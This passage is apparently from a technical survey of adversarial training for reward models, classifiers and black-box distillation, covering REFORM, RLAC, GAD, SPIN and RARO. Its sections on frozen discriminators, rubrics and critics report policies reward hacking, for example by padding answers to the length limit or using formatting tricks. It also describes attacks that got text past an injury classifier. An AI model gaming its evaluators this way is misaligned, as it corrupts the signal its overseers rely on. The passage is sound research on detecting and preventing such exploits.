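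That attacker used only the target's score, without a second model to identify bad answers. The experiment did not test a reward model hardened by Adv-RM, so it doesn't show that one would fail. But Adv-RM's attacker starts from a fluent language model and may never produce text this far from normal writing.

### Having people check every attack

Ziegler and colleagues had people label all the attacks on their injury classifier. A language model wrote sentences to continue short stories, and the classifier was meant to reject any that introduced an injury. Contractors wrote stories to fool it. They could submit a story if the classifier put the probability of injury below 5% but they believed the story described one. Other attacks came from GPT-3, which paraphrased earlier ones, and from contractors using a tool that suggested word replacements.

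| Source of attacks | Number in training data | Labeled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Labeling by source alone would have mislabeled about two thirds of these negatives. Paraphrases would have been mislabeled most often, partly because Ziegler and colleagues kept only those that the classifier accepted as harmless. That filter favors real attacks, but also paraphrases that no longer describe an injury. Human labels were also less reliable on attacks. Two labelers disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks in the test data, compared with 0.4% of ordinary examples.

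Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries before and after. These figures are for a very strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

Most of the attacks that still worked only implied an injury. But after about an hour with the same tool, one researcher got a sentence past the classifier in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, followed by a long digression about camouflaged ships. The contractors had not found anything so blatant. The project fell short of its original aim, which Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes as a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an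 injury.

### Choosing the class before the search

REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*) starts with two language models. One follows human preferences, and the other learned from the same preference data with the labels reversed. REFORM treats the first model's answers as good and the second's as bad, rather than inferring the label from disagreement. It then searches for answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

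To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM writes it one token at a time:

1. Take the five tokens that the well-behaved model considers most likely to come next.
2. Score the unfinished answer with each of them added.
3. Choose a token that gives a low score, with an allowance for how likely it is.
4. Repeat until the answer is complete.

The search for bad answers uses the badly behaved model to find answers with high scores. The formula for good answers, as printed, would favor unlikely tokens, so it has a sign error.

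REFORM differs from the other methods here by including good answers with low scores. Adv-RM adds only negatives, so it can't train the reward model to give underrated good answers higher scores. In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with erratic capital letters, scored −1.2, while a harmful answer scored 2.1. REFORM makes these two answers a new pair with the refusal preferred. Random changes to existing answers, or prompts based on known attributes, also found overrated bad answers but did poorly at finding underrated good ones.

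Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. Their method keeps a variant only if it reverses the ranking. But the reported datasets grew by exactly 10%, or two variants for every selected pair, which suggests that the filter removed nothing.

Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward model from scratch. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset and from 63.3% to 62.7% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, drops this small could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the existing model on the new pairs alone cut accuracy on the first dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing. The published version reports that robustness to changes such as misspellings, repetition and padding improved by 35% to 45% on average.

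REFORM's labels still depend on each answer's source, and its search can concentrate errors just as hard-negative mining does. If the well-behaved model sometimes writes a harmful answer, a reasonably accurate reward model will give that answer a low score, and the search will select it as a good answer scored too low. The preference data can also be wrong. In the cyberattack example, even the original preferred answer describes how to carry out the attack. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the search results but did not do this in their experiments.

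REFORM trains the reward model to prefer a garbled refusal to a fluent harmful answer, but none of its new pairs ranks a clean refusal above a garbled one. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that policies won't learn to write garbled text as long as training keeps them close to a fluent starting model.

### Confirming each alleged error

Some errors can be checked directly. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the critic reads each of the policy's outputs and names one probable error, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program would fail. An external validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia or checks the result of the test. If it confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

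RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% in eight-sentence biographies written by an eight-billion-parameter policy. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training with a frozen reward model reached 72.3%.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the validator mattered for a smaller policy by replacing its verdicts with random ones. They also tried a critic that stayed fixed during training.

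| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the policy ended slightly worse than it began. The policy trained with the frozen critic had the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it learned to state fewer facts.

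In the programming experiments, only 42% of the critic's tests exposed a real error at the start. This share fell to 34% over three rounds with a frozen critic and stayed above 39% with a trained one. Without a validator, most programs that the critic faulted would have become negative examples because of a test that revealed no error.

A reliable validator keeps correct outputs from being labeled bad, but outputs labeled good may still contain errors that the critic missed. Biographies by the larger trained policy still contained about three incorrect facts among 27. A critic that chose one of those facts at random would miss the errors 89% of the time, and the biography would count as good. RLAC therefore depends on the critic to find errors as well as on the validator to confirm them. For qualities such as tact or helpfulness, there may be nothing like Wikipedia or a program test to check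 against.

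## Students trained against a discriminator of teacher text

When answers can't be checked against a source like Wikipedia, a stronger model's answers can serve as the standard. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to their best models usually return only text, without token probabilities, so the student has to learn from stored answers. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce each stored answer token by token. This trains the student only to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

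In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the training loop to this problem at Microsoft, using a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The positives are about 200,000 answers that GPT-5-Chat gave to questions from real chatbot users, and the negatives are the student's current answers to the same questions. Nobody rates any answers, and training doesn't query the teacher again once its answers are stored.

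### How GAD trains the student

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. It trains to minimize the pairwise loss, with the teacher's answer as the winner and the student's answer to the same prompt as the loser. The student trains to raise the scores of its own answers, which increases this loss. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO turns their scores into advantages. The discriminator learns by comparing each of the eight student answers with the same teacher answer.

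Both models first go through a warmup of one pass over the data. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Adversarial training then runs for two passes.

To measure quality, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each test question, then rate both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the student matched the reference. This scale is compressed, so if the reference always gets an 8, a rise from 49.2 to 50.8 means the student's rating went from about 7.7 to 8.3. The table shows results on 500 held-out questions from the same source as the training data. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, with an average length of 329 tokens.

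| Student | Score before | Score, fine-tuning | Score, GAD | Tokens before | Tokens, fine-tuning | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

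GAD also improved scores on questions from other collections, where fine-tuning sometimes lowered them. On Dolly, a set of instructions written by people, fine-tuning lowered the 7B student's score from 47.6 to 47.2, while GAD raised it to 48.5. In almost every comparison, human raters preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the pairs and the rival answers in fewer than 30%.

The 14B student ended up with about the same rating as its teacher, but in training each of its answers was still labeled worse than the teacher's answer it was paired with. If the two models really are equally good, about half of those labels are wrong.

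### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Ye and colleagues also trained a student against a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned the student for one pass, then trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes and used the frozen discriminator's score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began reward hacking. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. They saw no such breakdown with the co-trained discriminator in a run of about 2,400 steps, including warmup.

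The frozen discriminator had never seen answers of that length from the student, so nothing in its training data counted against them.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports the same contrast for a much simpler discriminator that sees only eight features of an answer, including its length. The frozen version came to reward length, and refitting it during training suppressed this. Each refit gives half the weight to the initial data and half to a buffer of recent answers paired with expert answers. In robotics, frozen classifiers of goal images failed in a similar way.

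Co-training did not completely solve the length problem. For each experiment, Ye and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. They don't define "acceptable," but needing the rule suggests that length still drifted in some runs. Even the selected GAD students wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. An ideal discriminator would have pushed the students back toward shorter answers, because extra length was more common in their answers (the negatives) than in the teacher's (the positives). This could be a mild case of the lasting blind spots that Wang and colleagues expect when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. The extra length may also have raised the scores, since GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail in its ratings.

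### What the warmup and the loss contribute

Ye and colleagues removed or changed one part of GAD at a time. "Other sets" is the average over three collections that the students did not train on.

| Setting | 7B student | 7B, other sets | 3B student | 3B, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| No warmup for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 | — | — |
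| No warmup for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 | — | — |
| Logistic loss instead of pairwise | — | — | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| Discriminator about twice as large | 50.5 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 46.9 |

The student scored lower without its warmup, which Ye and colleagues attribute to it starting so far from the teacher that the discriminator can easily separate them. Without the discriminator's warmup, the adversarial stage gave no improvement over fine-tuning. A larger discriminator did not help either. It should be better at telling teacher text from student text, but that doesn't guarantee it can rank the student's own answers, which the student's training requires.

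With the logistic loss, GAD lost most of its gain on the 3B student. This is odd, because in theory both losses lead to the same advantages.

### Why the pairwise score is a density ratio

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a 2026 Meta study by Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, proves that the best pairwise score is the logarithm of the density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The proof is for one prompt with a finite list of possible answers. The teacher gives answer i with frequency pᵢ, the answer occurs among the negatives with frequency qᵢ, and its score is rᵢ. Every pᵢ and qᵢ must be above zero.

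Take any two answers, i and j, and let d = rᵢ − rⱼ. They can meet in two ways. Either the teacher wrote i and the student wrote j, which happens with probability pᵢqⱼ, or the reverse, with probability pⱼqᵢ. Together these cases contribute

pᵢqⱼ · ln(1 + e^(−d)) + pⱼqᵢ · ln(1 + e^d)

to the average loss. This function is convex in d, so it has its minimum where the derivative is zero. That happens when e^d = pᵢqⱼ / (pⱼqᵢ), or

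d = ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The scores rᵢ = ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + c satisfy this equation for every pair at once, so they minimize the whole loss. The constant c can differ between prompts, but GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so it cancels.

With balanced data, the logistic loss also gives log-odds of ln(p/q). The advantage of the pairwise loss in GAD must therefore come from how real networks train on limited data. Ye and colleagues credit the pairwise loss with more stable training.

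Because q is in the formula, the choice of negatives changes the reward. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student 20%. With fresh negatives only, A's score exceeds B's by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

Suppose that earlier students gave A half the time and that half of the negatives come from them. A then makes up 35% of the negatives and B 65%, so the gap shrinks to

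ln(0.8/0.35) − ln(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01.

A still scores higher, but the reward depends less on the latest version of the student. The smaller gap wouldn't affect GRPO in this example, because when a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Old negatives can change the update only when there are at least three kinds of answer.

### Failures that leave the training data

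Ma and colleagues describe such a case, with a correct answer, an invented one and a refusal. The numbers in this table are made up to show how large the effect can be.

| Answer | Teacher | Earlier students | Latest student | Score, fresh negatives | Score, half from earlier students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented | 5% | 49% | 1% | 1.61 | −1.61 |
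| Refusal | 5% | 1% | 49% | −2.28 | −1.61 |

The student has just switched from inventing facts to refusing. Invented answers are now rarer in its output than in the teacher's, so if the negatives come only from the current student, the discriminator scores invented answers highest, even above correct ones. Training on that score would push the student back toward inventing facts. If half the negatives come from earlier students, the correct answer ranks first again.

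A real discriminator learns from samples, so if a failure doesn't appear in the latest batch, nothing in that batch trains the discriminator to keep the failure's score low. Later updates can then raise that score by accident, and the student can rediscover the failure.

Image-generation researchers had described this cycle years earlier. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) attributes it to catastrophic forgetting, neural networks' tendency to lose old skills as they learn new ones. A generator can return to images that the discriminator once recognized as fake, so the cycle may repeat. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that adding a single old fake example improved convergence in a very small GAN. It also warns that the number of stored examples needed to represent a distribution grows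 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) directly measured how a text discriminator forgets the generator's older samples. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a summary was human-written averaged 0.23 for the generator's current samples, 0.31 for samples from one training pass earlier, and 0.79 for human summaries. The researchers therefore replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with older samples.

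The sampling method mattered much more than the age of the text. The same discriminator had trained only on more random samples. When the generator always chose the most likely next word, the discriminator's average score was 0.76, almost as high as for human text. Old negatives would not fix this, because they come from the same kind of sampling as the rest of the training samples.

### A pool of recent comparisons

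Ma and colleagues added a replay pool of old comparisons to GAD. Each comparison contains a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the student. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons and discards the oldest first. Once it has enough, it supplies half of each discriminator batch of 256. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator trains on the same number of examples as in ordinary GAD. The student's own updates use only fresh answers.

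They trained two students on GPT-5-Chat answers, with three random seeds each. For each seed, the runs with and without a pool used the same warmup and data order. Three language models judged the students' answers. The table gives averages over four test sets, on the same kind of scale as before.

| Student | Judge | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
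| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points and raised scores for every combination of student, judge and test set. These 24 comparisons share prompts and answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments. Still, the gain is large compared with GAD's own gain over fine-tuning. For the Qwen student, two of the three judges scored ordinary GAD only 0.5 and 0.1 points above fine-tuning.

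The discriminator was also steadier with the pool. Before each of the 748 adversarial updates in one run, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's new one. In ordinary GAD, this accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. With the pool, it fell below 50% once, to 46%. In each of these dips, the student's answer outscored the teacher's in most pairs. Since accuracy was usually far higher, the student had probably found an exploit that later updates removed.

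Average discriminator accuracy was 89.4% without the pool and 90.3% with it. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) treats 50% as the level at which a student can't be told from its teacher, so these students were still easy to recognize. But Ye and colleagues' 7B student came within a point of the teacher in GPT-4o's ratings. Many of the differences a discriminator detects may therefore have little to do with quality, though the reward still pushes the student to remove them.

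Old negatives also bias the reward. In the earlier geometry example, when half the negatives were old samples, the reward still favored algebra after the policy used it as often as the positives did. The policy would have to use algebra in 70% of its outputs before algebra's share of the negatives reached 40%, matching the positives, and the extra reward disappeared.

Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the reward more accurate if it reduces the random error by more than the square of the bias it adds. They assume this reduction rather than derive it. In their experiments the bias should be small, because the pool covers only the last 16 steps, about 2% of adversarial training. A pool this short contains no failures from much earlier, so its benefit probably comes from smoothing over recent batches. A longer pool would include older failures and, since earlier students were weaker,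 mislabel fewer good answers, but it would also add more bias.

### Spreading out the scores within a group

GRPO learns from differences among the student's own answers, while the discriminator's loss compares those answers only with the teacher's. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed average student score, this loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If the student answers score 1 and −1 instead, the average loss is 0.181. The loss curve bends upward, so the higher-scoring answer adds more loss than the lower-scoring one removes.

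This is consistent with the density-ratio result, which averages over everything the teacher might write. GAD stores only one teacher answer per prompt, and a discriminator can achieve a low loss by recognizing teacher text, without ranking the student's answers.

To see how often this happens, Cui and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each group's scores by that of all scores at the same step. The ratio was below 0.15 in about 8.5% of GAD's groups, and this share hardly changed over 1,500 steps. GRPO scales the scores in such a group up to the usual size, which also amplifies their noise. For a small Llama student, doubling the number of answers per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

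Their remedy has two parts. While the discriminator trains, a penalty applies to differences between the eight sorted scores and evenly spaced percentiles of a bell curve centered on the group's average. These targets lie about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below that average. Before GRPO computes the advantages, a second step standardizes the scores and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs. A standardized score of 2 becomes 2.83 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.35, so the best and worst answers stand out more.

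The table shows results for a student with 1.5 billion parameters. Math500 is a set of 500 math problems with known answers. The teacher's outputs again averaged 329 tokens.

| Training | Judge's score | Math500 accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93 | 46.4% | 318 |
| Fine-tuning | 45.43 | 39.8% | 310 |
| GAD | 46.05 | 44.0% | 396 |
| GAD with both changes | 47.36 | 49.6% | 336 |

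GAD raised the judge's score by four points but did not improve the student's math. The share of the 500 math problems the student solved fell from 46.4% to 44.0%, which could be due to chance. Only 3.4% of the training prompts involved math, so the student could come to resemble its teacher in most respects without getting better at math. The two changes together improved the student's math and brought its answers back close to the teacher's length, which suggests that noisy advantages had contributed to the extra length.

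The two changes worked better together than either did alone. After one adversarial pass, a 3B student scored 48.44 with GAD, 47.52 with the penalty, 48.88 with the power step and 50.19 with both changes. The extra computation took about 0.1% of the training time.

The penalty doesn't ensure that the discriminator ranks the answers correctly. It requires the same spread of scores for eight equally good answers as for a mixture of good and bad ones. Cui and colleagues show that the resulting advantages are less sensitive to noise, but a stable ranking can still reward the wrong things.

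### Written criteria instead of a discriminator

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, use the teacher's answers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading. Their method, ROPD, repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. Give the teacher model four of its own answers and the student's eight current ones.
2. Have it write 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria that good answers should meet and the student's often don't, each with a weight from 1 to 5.
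3. Have it check every student answer against each criterion, without seeing the teacher's answers or who wrote the text.
4. Set the reward to the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight.

In one example, the task is to find a whole number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the expression is always odd. One student answer factored the expression correctly but didn't include the general argument. It met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77. Another contained a made-up derivation and a guess of 337, and earned 5 points, for a reward of 0.23. When the teacher model gave a single overall score instead, the two answers got 0.70 and 0.55.

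ROPD gives an answer the full reward if it meets every criterion, however often the student has met them all before. It doesn't label an answer bad just because the student wrote it.

Hong and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter student on math problems, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

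| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.2% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% |
| One overall score from GPT-5.2 | 62.5% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 60.8% |
| Rubric, with one teacher answer instead of four | 47.1% |
| Rubric, with the source of each answer visible | 61.8% |
| Full ROPD | 65.0% |

Most of the lead over GAD comes from having GPT-5.2 judge every answer during training. Training with only an overall score from the judge reaches 62.5%, and the rubric's extra 2.5 points could be noise, since there are only 30 problems. GAD used only stored text. Hong and colleagues suspect that its discriminator separated student from teacher too easily on these problems and then hardly distinguished among the student's attempts. That explanation fits the lower scores that Ye and colleagues saw when they skipped the student's warmup.

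A small set of positives can make results worse. Using one teacher answer was worse than using none, probably because the criteria copied details of that answer and penalized other valid solutions.

Resemblance to a teacher can also be a misleading measure of correctness. In a separate test with an open teacher model, Hong and colleagues compared rewards on a fixed set of solutions to the AIME problems. The AUC for distinguishing correct from wrong solutions was 0.90 for the rubric reward and 0.35 for the teacher's probability of the text. An AUC below 0.5 means that the teacher tended to assign higher probability to wrong solutions than to correct ones.

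Students can exploit rubrics too. Hong and colleagues found answers that earned high rewards through formatting tricks or keywords in fewer than 2% of cases, mostly early in training. They attribute this low rate to a heavily weighted criterion in each rubric that checks whether the final answer is correct. But their printed instructions require only that the answer address the question in the right form, and forbid criteria that require matching one teacher's result. In the example above, the guess of 337 met the criterion for giving a final answer.

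ROPD also needs a capable judge throughout training, which costs an estimated $1,500 for a full run, whereas GAD can reuse its stored answers for free.

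## Learning to reason from expert answers alone

GAD always labels the teacher's answer as better, so more of its labels are wrong as the student improves. Two other methods for language models, SPIN and RARO, help show how a fixed set of good answers affects a policy that approaches their level.

### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which repeats three steps:

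1. The current model answers the prompts in a fixed dataset.
2. Each of its answers becomes the loser in a pair with the dataset's answer.
3. A new model trains on these pairs and then replaces the current one.

SPIN has no separate discriminator. An answer's score is λ times the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. With y as the dataset's answer and y′ as the old model's, the loss is the average of ln(1 + e^(−d)), where

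d = λ · ln(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) − λ · ln(p_new(y′) / p_old(y′)).

This is the pairwise loss, and it has the same form as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. SPIN replaces those preferences with a fixed rule.

If the new model can represent the best solution, its probabilities are proportional to p_old · (p_data/p_old)^(1/λ), where p_old is an answer's probability under the previous model and p_data is how common the answer is in the dataset. Suppose λ = 2, and 80% of the dataset's answers use algebra but only 20% of the model's do. The next three versions of the model use algebra 50%, 67% and 74% of the time. The steps get smaller, and learning stops when the model matches the dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits performance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise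 describes SPIN as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

Their results also flattened out. A seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1.0 together. After the first round, the model matched one trained by DPO on 62,000 comparisons rated by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues call their 50,000 positive examples human-annotated, but the answers come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.

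Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that if the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, d is zero and the loss is 0.69 whatever the new model does, so the pair provides no training signal. They conclude that any model then becomes optimal, but this requires the answers themselves to be identical. If only the distributions match, each pair is equally likely in either order, and any change to the model raises the average loss.

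The second weakness is that a high score doesn't make an answer likely. If training doubles the probability of the dataset's answer from 0.1% to 0.2% and leaves the model's own answer at 5%, the dataset's answer scores higher, but the model still writes its own 25 times as often. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the new model's probabilities directly. They also add a comparison that ranks the current model's answer above one from the initial model, to give recent outputs some credit for progress. With a quarter of the data, their method performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning on all of it.

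*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of wrong labels. They note that some dataset answers are no better than the model's, and that SPIN's scores can grow without limit as it tries to separate the two. Their version, SPIF, pulls the scores of dataset answers toward a fixed positive value and those of the model's answers toward a fixed negative one. This limits how large the scores become, but a good answer from the model still gets the negative target.

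Three rounds of training raised a four-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks from 63.2 to 66.7 with SPIF, 64.8 with SPIN and 64.9 with supervised fine-tuning. On a 14-billion-parameter model, SPIF raised the average only from 72.9 to 74.0. The smaller gain could mean that the dataset limits how well a model can perform, but a stronger model also has less room to improve on these tests.

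### A critic that can declare a tie

SPIN's discriminator scores an answer by a ratio of two probabilities, without checking the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), from Together AI and MIT, uses a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Its method, RARO, trains a policy to reason before answering, using questions and expert answers that contain no reasoning. Supervised training is awkward here because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the answer's probability is a sum over all of them.

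In the simplest version, the critic classifies a single answer as the expert's or the policy's. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is correct, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic classifies its answer as the expert's. Like GAIL's discriminator, this critic can do no better than chance once the policy's answers match the expert's. If the policy then generates 16 answers to a question, about eight get a reward of 1 by chance, and training makes those eight more likely.

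RARO instead shows the critic both answers to the same question, without the policy's reasoning. The critic names the expert's answer or declares a tie. These are the rewards in the two math tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

When the critic can't tell two answers apart, guessing earns it 0.5 on average, slightly less than calling a tie. Naming an answer earns more once the critic is more than 55% sure. If all of the policy's answers tie, they all earn 0.6, so training has no reward differences to learn from. A policy that matches the expert therefore stays the same instead of changing in response to random rewards.

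If the expert is always right and the critic checks every answer perfectly, the policy gets a reward of 0.6 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is a true verifier's reward on a smaller scale. With a weaker critic, a wrong answer that fools the critic more than 60% of the time gets a higher reward than a correct one, so training can favor answers that exploit the critic. RARO draws half of its comparisons from a replay pool of all past answers so that the critic can still recognize old exploits.

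One language model plays both roles, so a training step takes only 15% to 32% longer than one with a verifier. But RARO needs more steps because the critic has to learn too.

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poems

In Countdown, the policy has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. The expert is GPT-5, and Cai and colleagues dropped every puzzle it couldn't solve. DeepMath consists of about 103,000 math problems with known answers. For the poetry task, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each one and judge the policy's poems against the originals.

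| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry win rate, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| True verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | — |

DPO resembles SPIN because it always ranks the expert's answer above the model's own. On Countdown, DPO's accuracy fell to 32.2% by the third round. Both DPO and supervised training learn from answers without reasoning, which puts them at a disadvantage. RARO's lead on Countdown depends on having enough tokens to reason. With only 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of the puzzles, fewer than the supervised model. With 4,096 tokens at test time, it solved 61.3%.

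On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that training with a verifier did, but on DeepMath it achieved only 60%. Checking a Countdown answer takes a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer can mean solving the whole problem.

The poetry result is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to pick the best of several answers from the policy in a knockout tournament. With the 7B model, this raised DeepMath accuracy from 57.5% to 68.4%, so the critic had evidently learned to recognize correct answers, but the poetry win rate stayed at 25.0%.

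A much simpler reward may work about as well for poems. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a 1.5B model for textual similarity to the expert's poem. The model scored 68.0 out of 100 when trained with a modified form of GRPO and 54.6 with ordinary GRPO. RARO scored 67.8 at the same size, though the two papers may not have used the same judge. If the scores are comparable, a policy can reach RARO's level without a critic that recognizes good poetry.

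Training on poems was also less stable, with rewards that rose and fell repeatedly. Cai and colleagues compare this to image discriminators that overfit to temporary flaws. The instability may come partly from the critic's reward for declaring a tie, which they set to 0.5 in this task. With that setting, even a slight suspicion gives the critic a higher expected reward for naming a poem than for declaring a tie.

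### Removing one part at a time

Cai and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath, leaving out one of RARO's main parts each time. For comparison, supervised training reached 35.7% and the untrained model 29.6%.

| Version | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
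| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay pool | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of almost two percentage points from the choice of test problems alone, so the differences for the tie option and the shared model could be due to chance. The drop without the replay pool is more convincing, and the training curves support it. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing widely as the policy cycled through exploits it had used before, and eventually the critic output only ties.

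The critic that didn't reason also eventually labeled every pair a tie, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. A high share of ties is not a problem in itself, since about 70% of verdicts were ties after 150 steps with the full method. The runs that broke down still scored higher than the untrained model, partly because Cai and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. For math, selecting that checkpoint appears to rely on known answers, which a task without a verifier would not have.

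### Can the policy pass its experts?

The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, even when the other answer is better. If the policy writes an answer that is recognizably better than anything the expert would write, the critic can tell from its quality that the other answer is the expert's, and the policy gets no reward. Allowing ties helps little, because a tie gives the same reward for a slightly better answer as for an equally good one.

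One reply is that correctness may be the easiest way for the critic to identify the expert's answer. In the math tasks, the critic is told to judge which answer is correct, and it sees only final answers, which contain few stylistic clues. In one example, where the answer to an integral is π, the critic solves the integral itself to find out which answer is right.

This works until the policy becomes as accurate as the expert. Suppose the expert answers 90% of questions correctly, the policy answers 50% correctly, and their errors are independent. When only one answer is correct, the expert gave it 90% of the time (45% of all questions, against 5% for the policy). The critic therefore does best by picking the correct answer as the expert's, so the policy earns the full reward on questions where only the expert was wrong.

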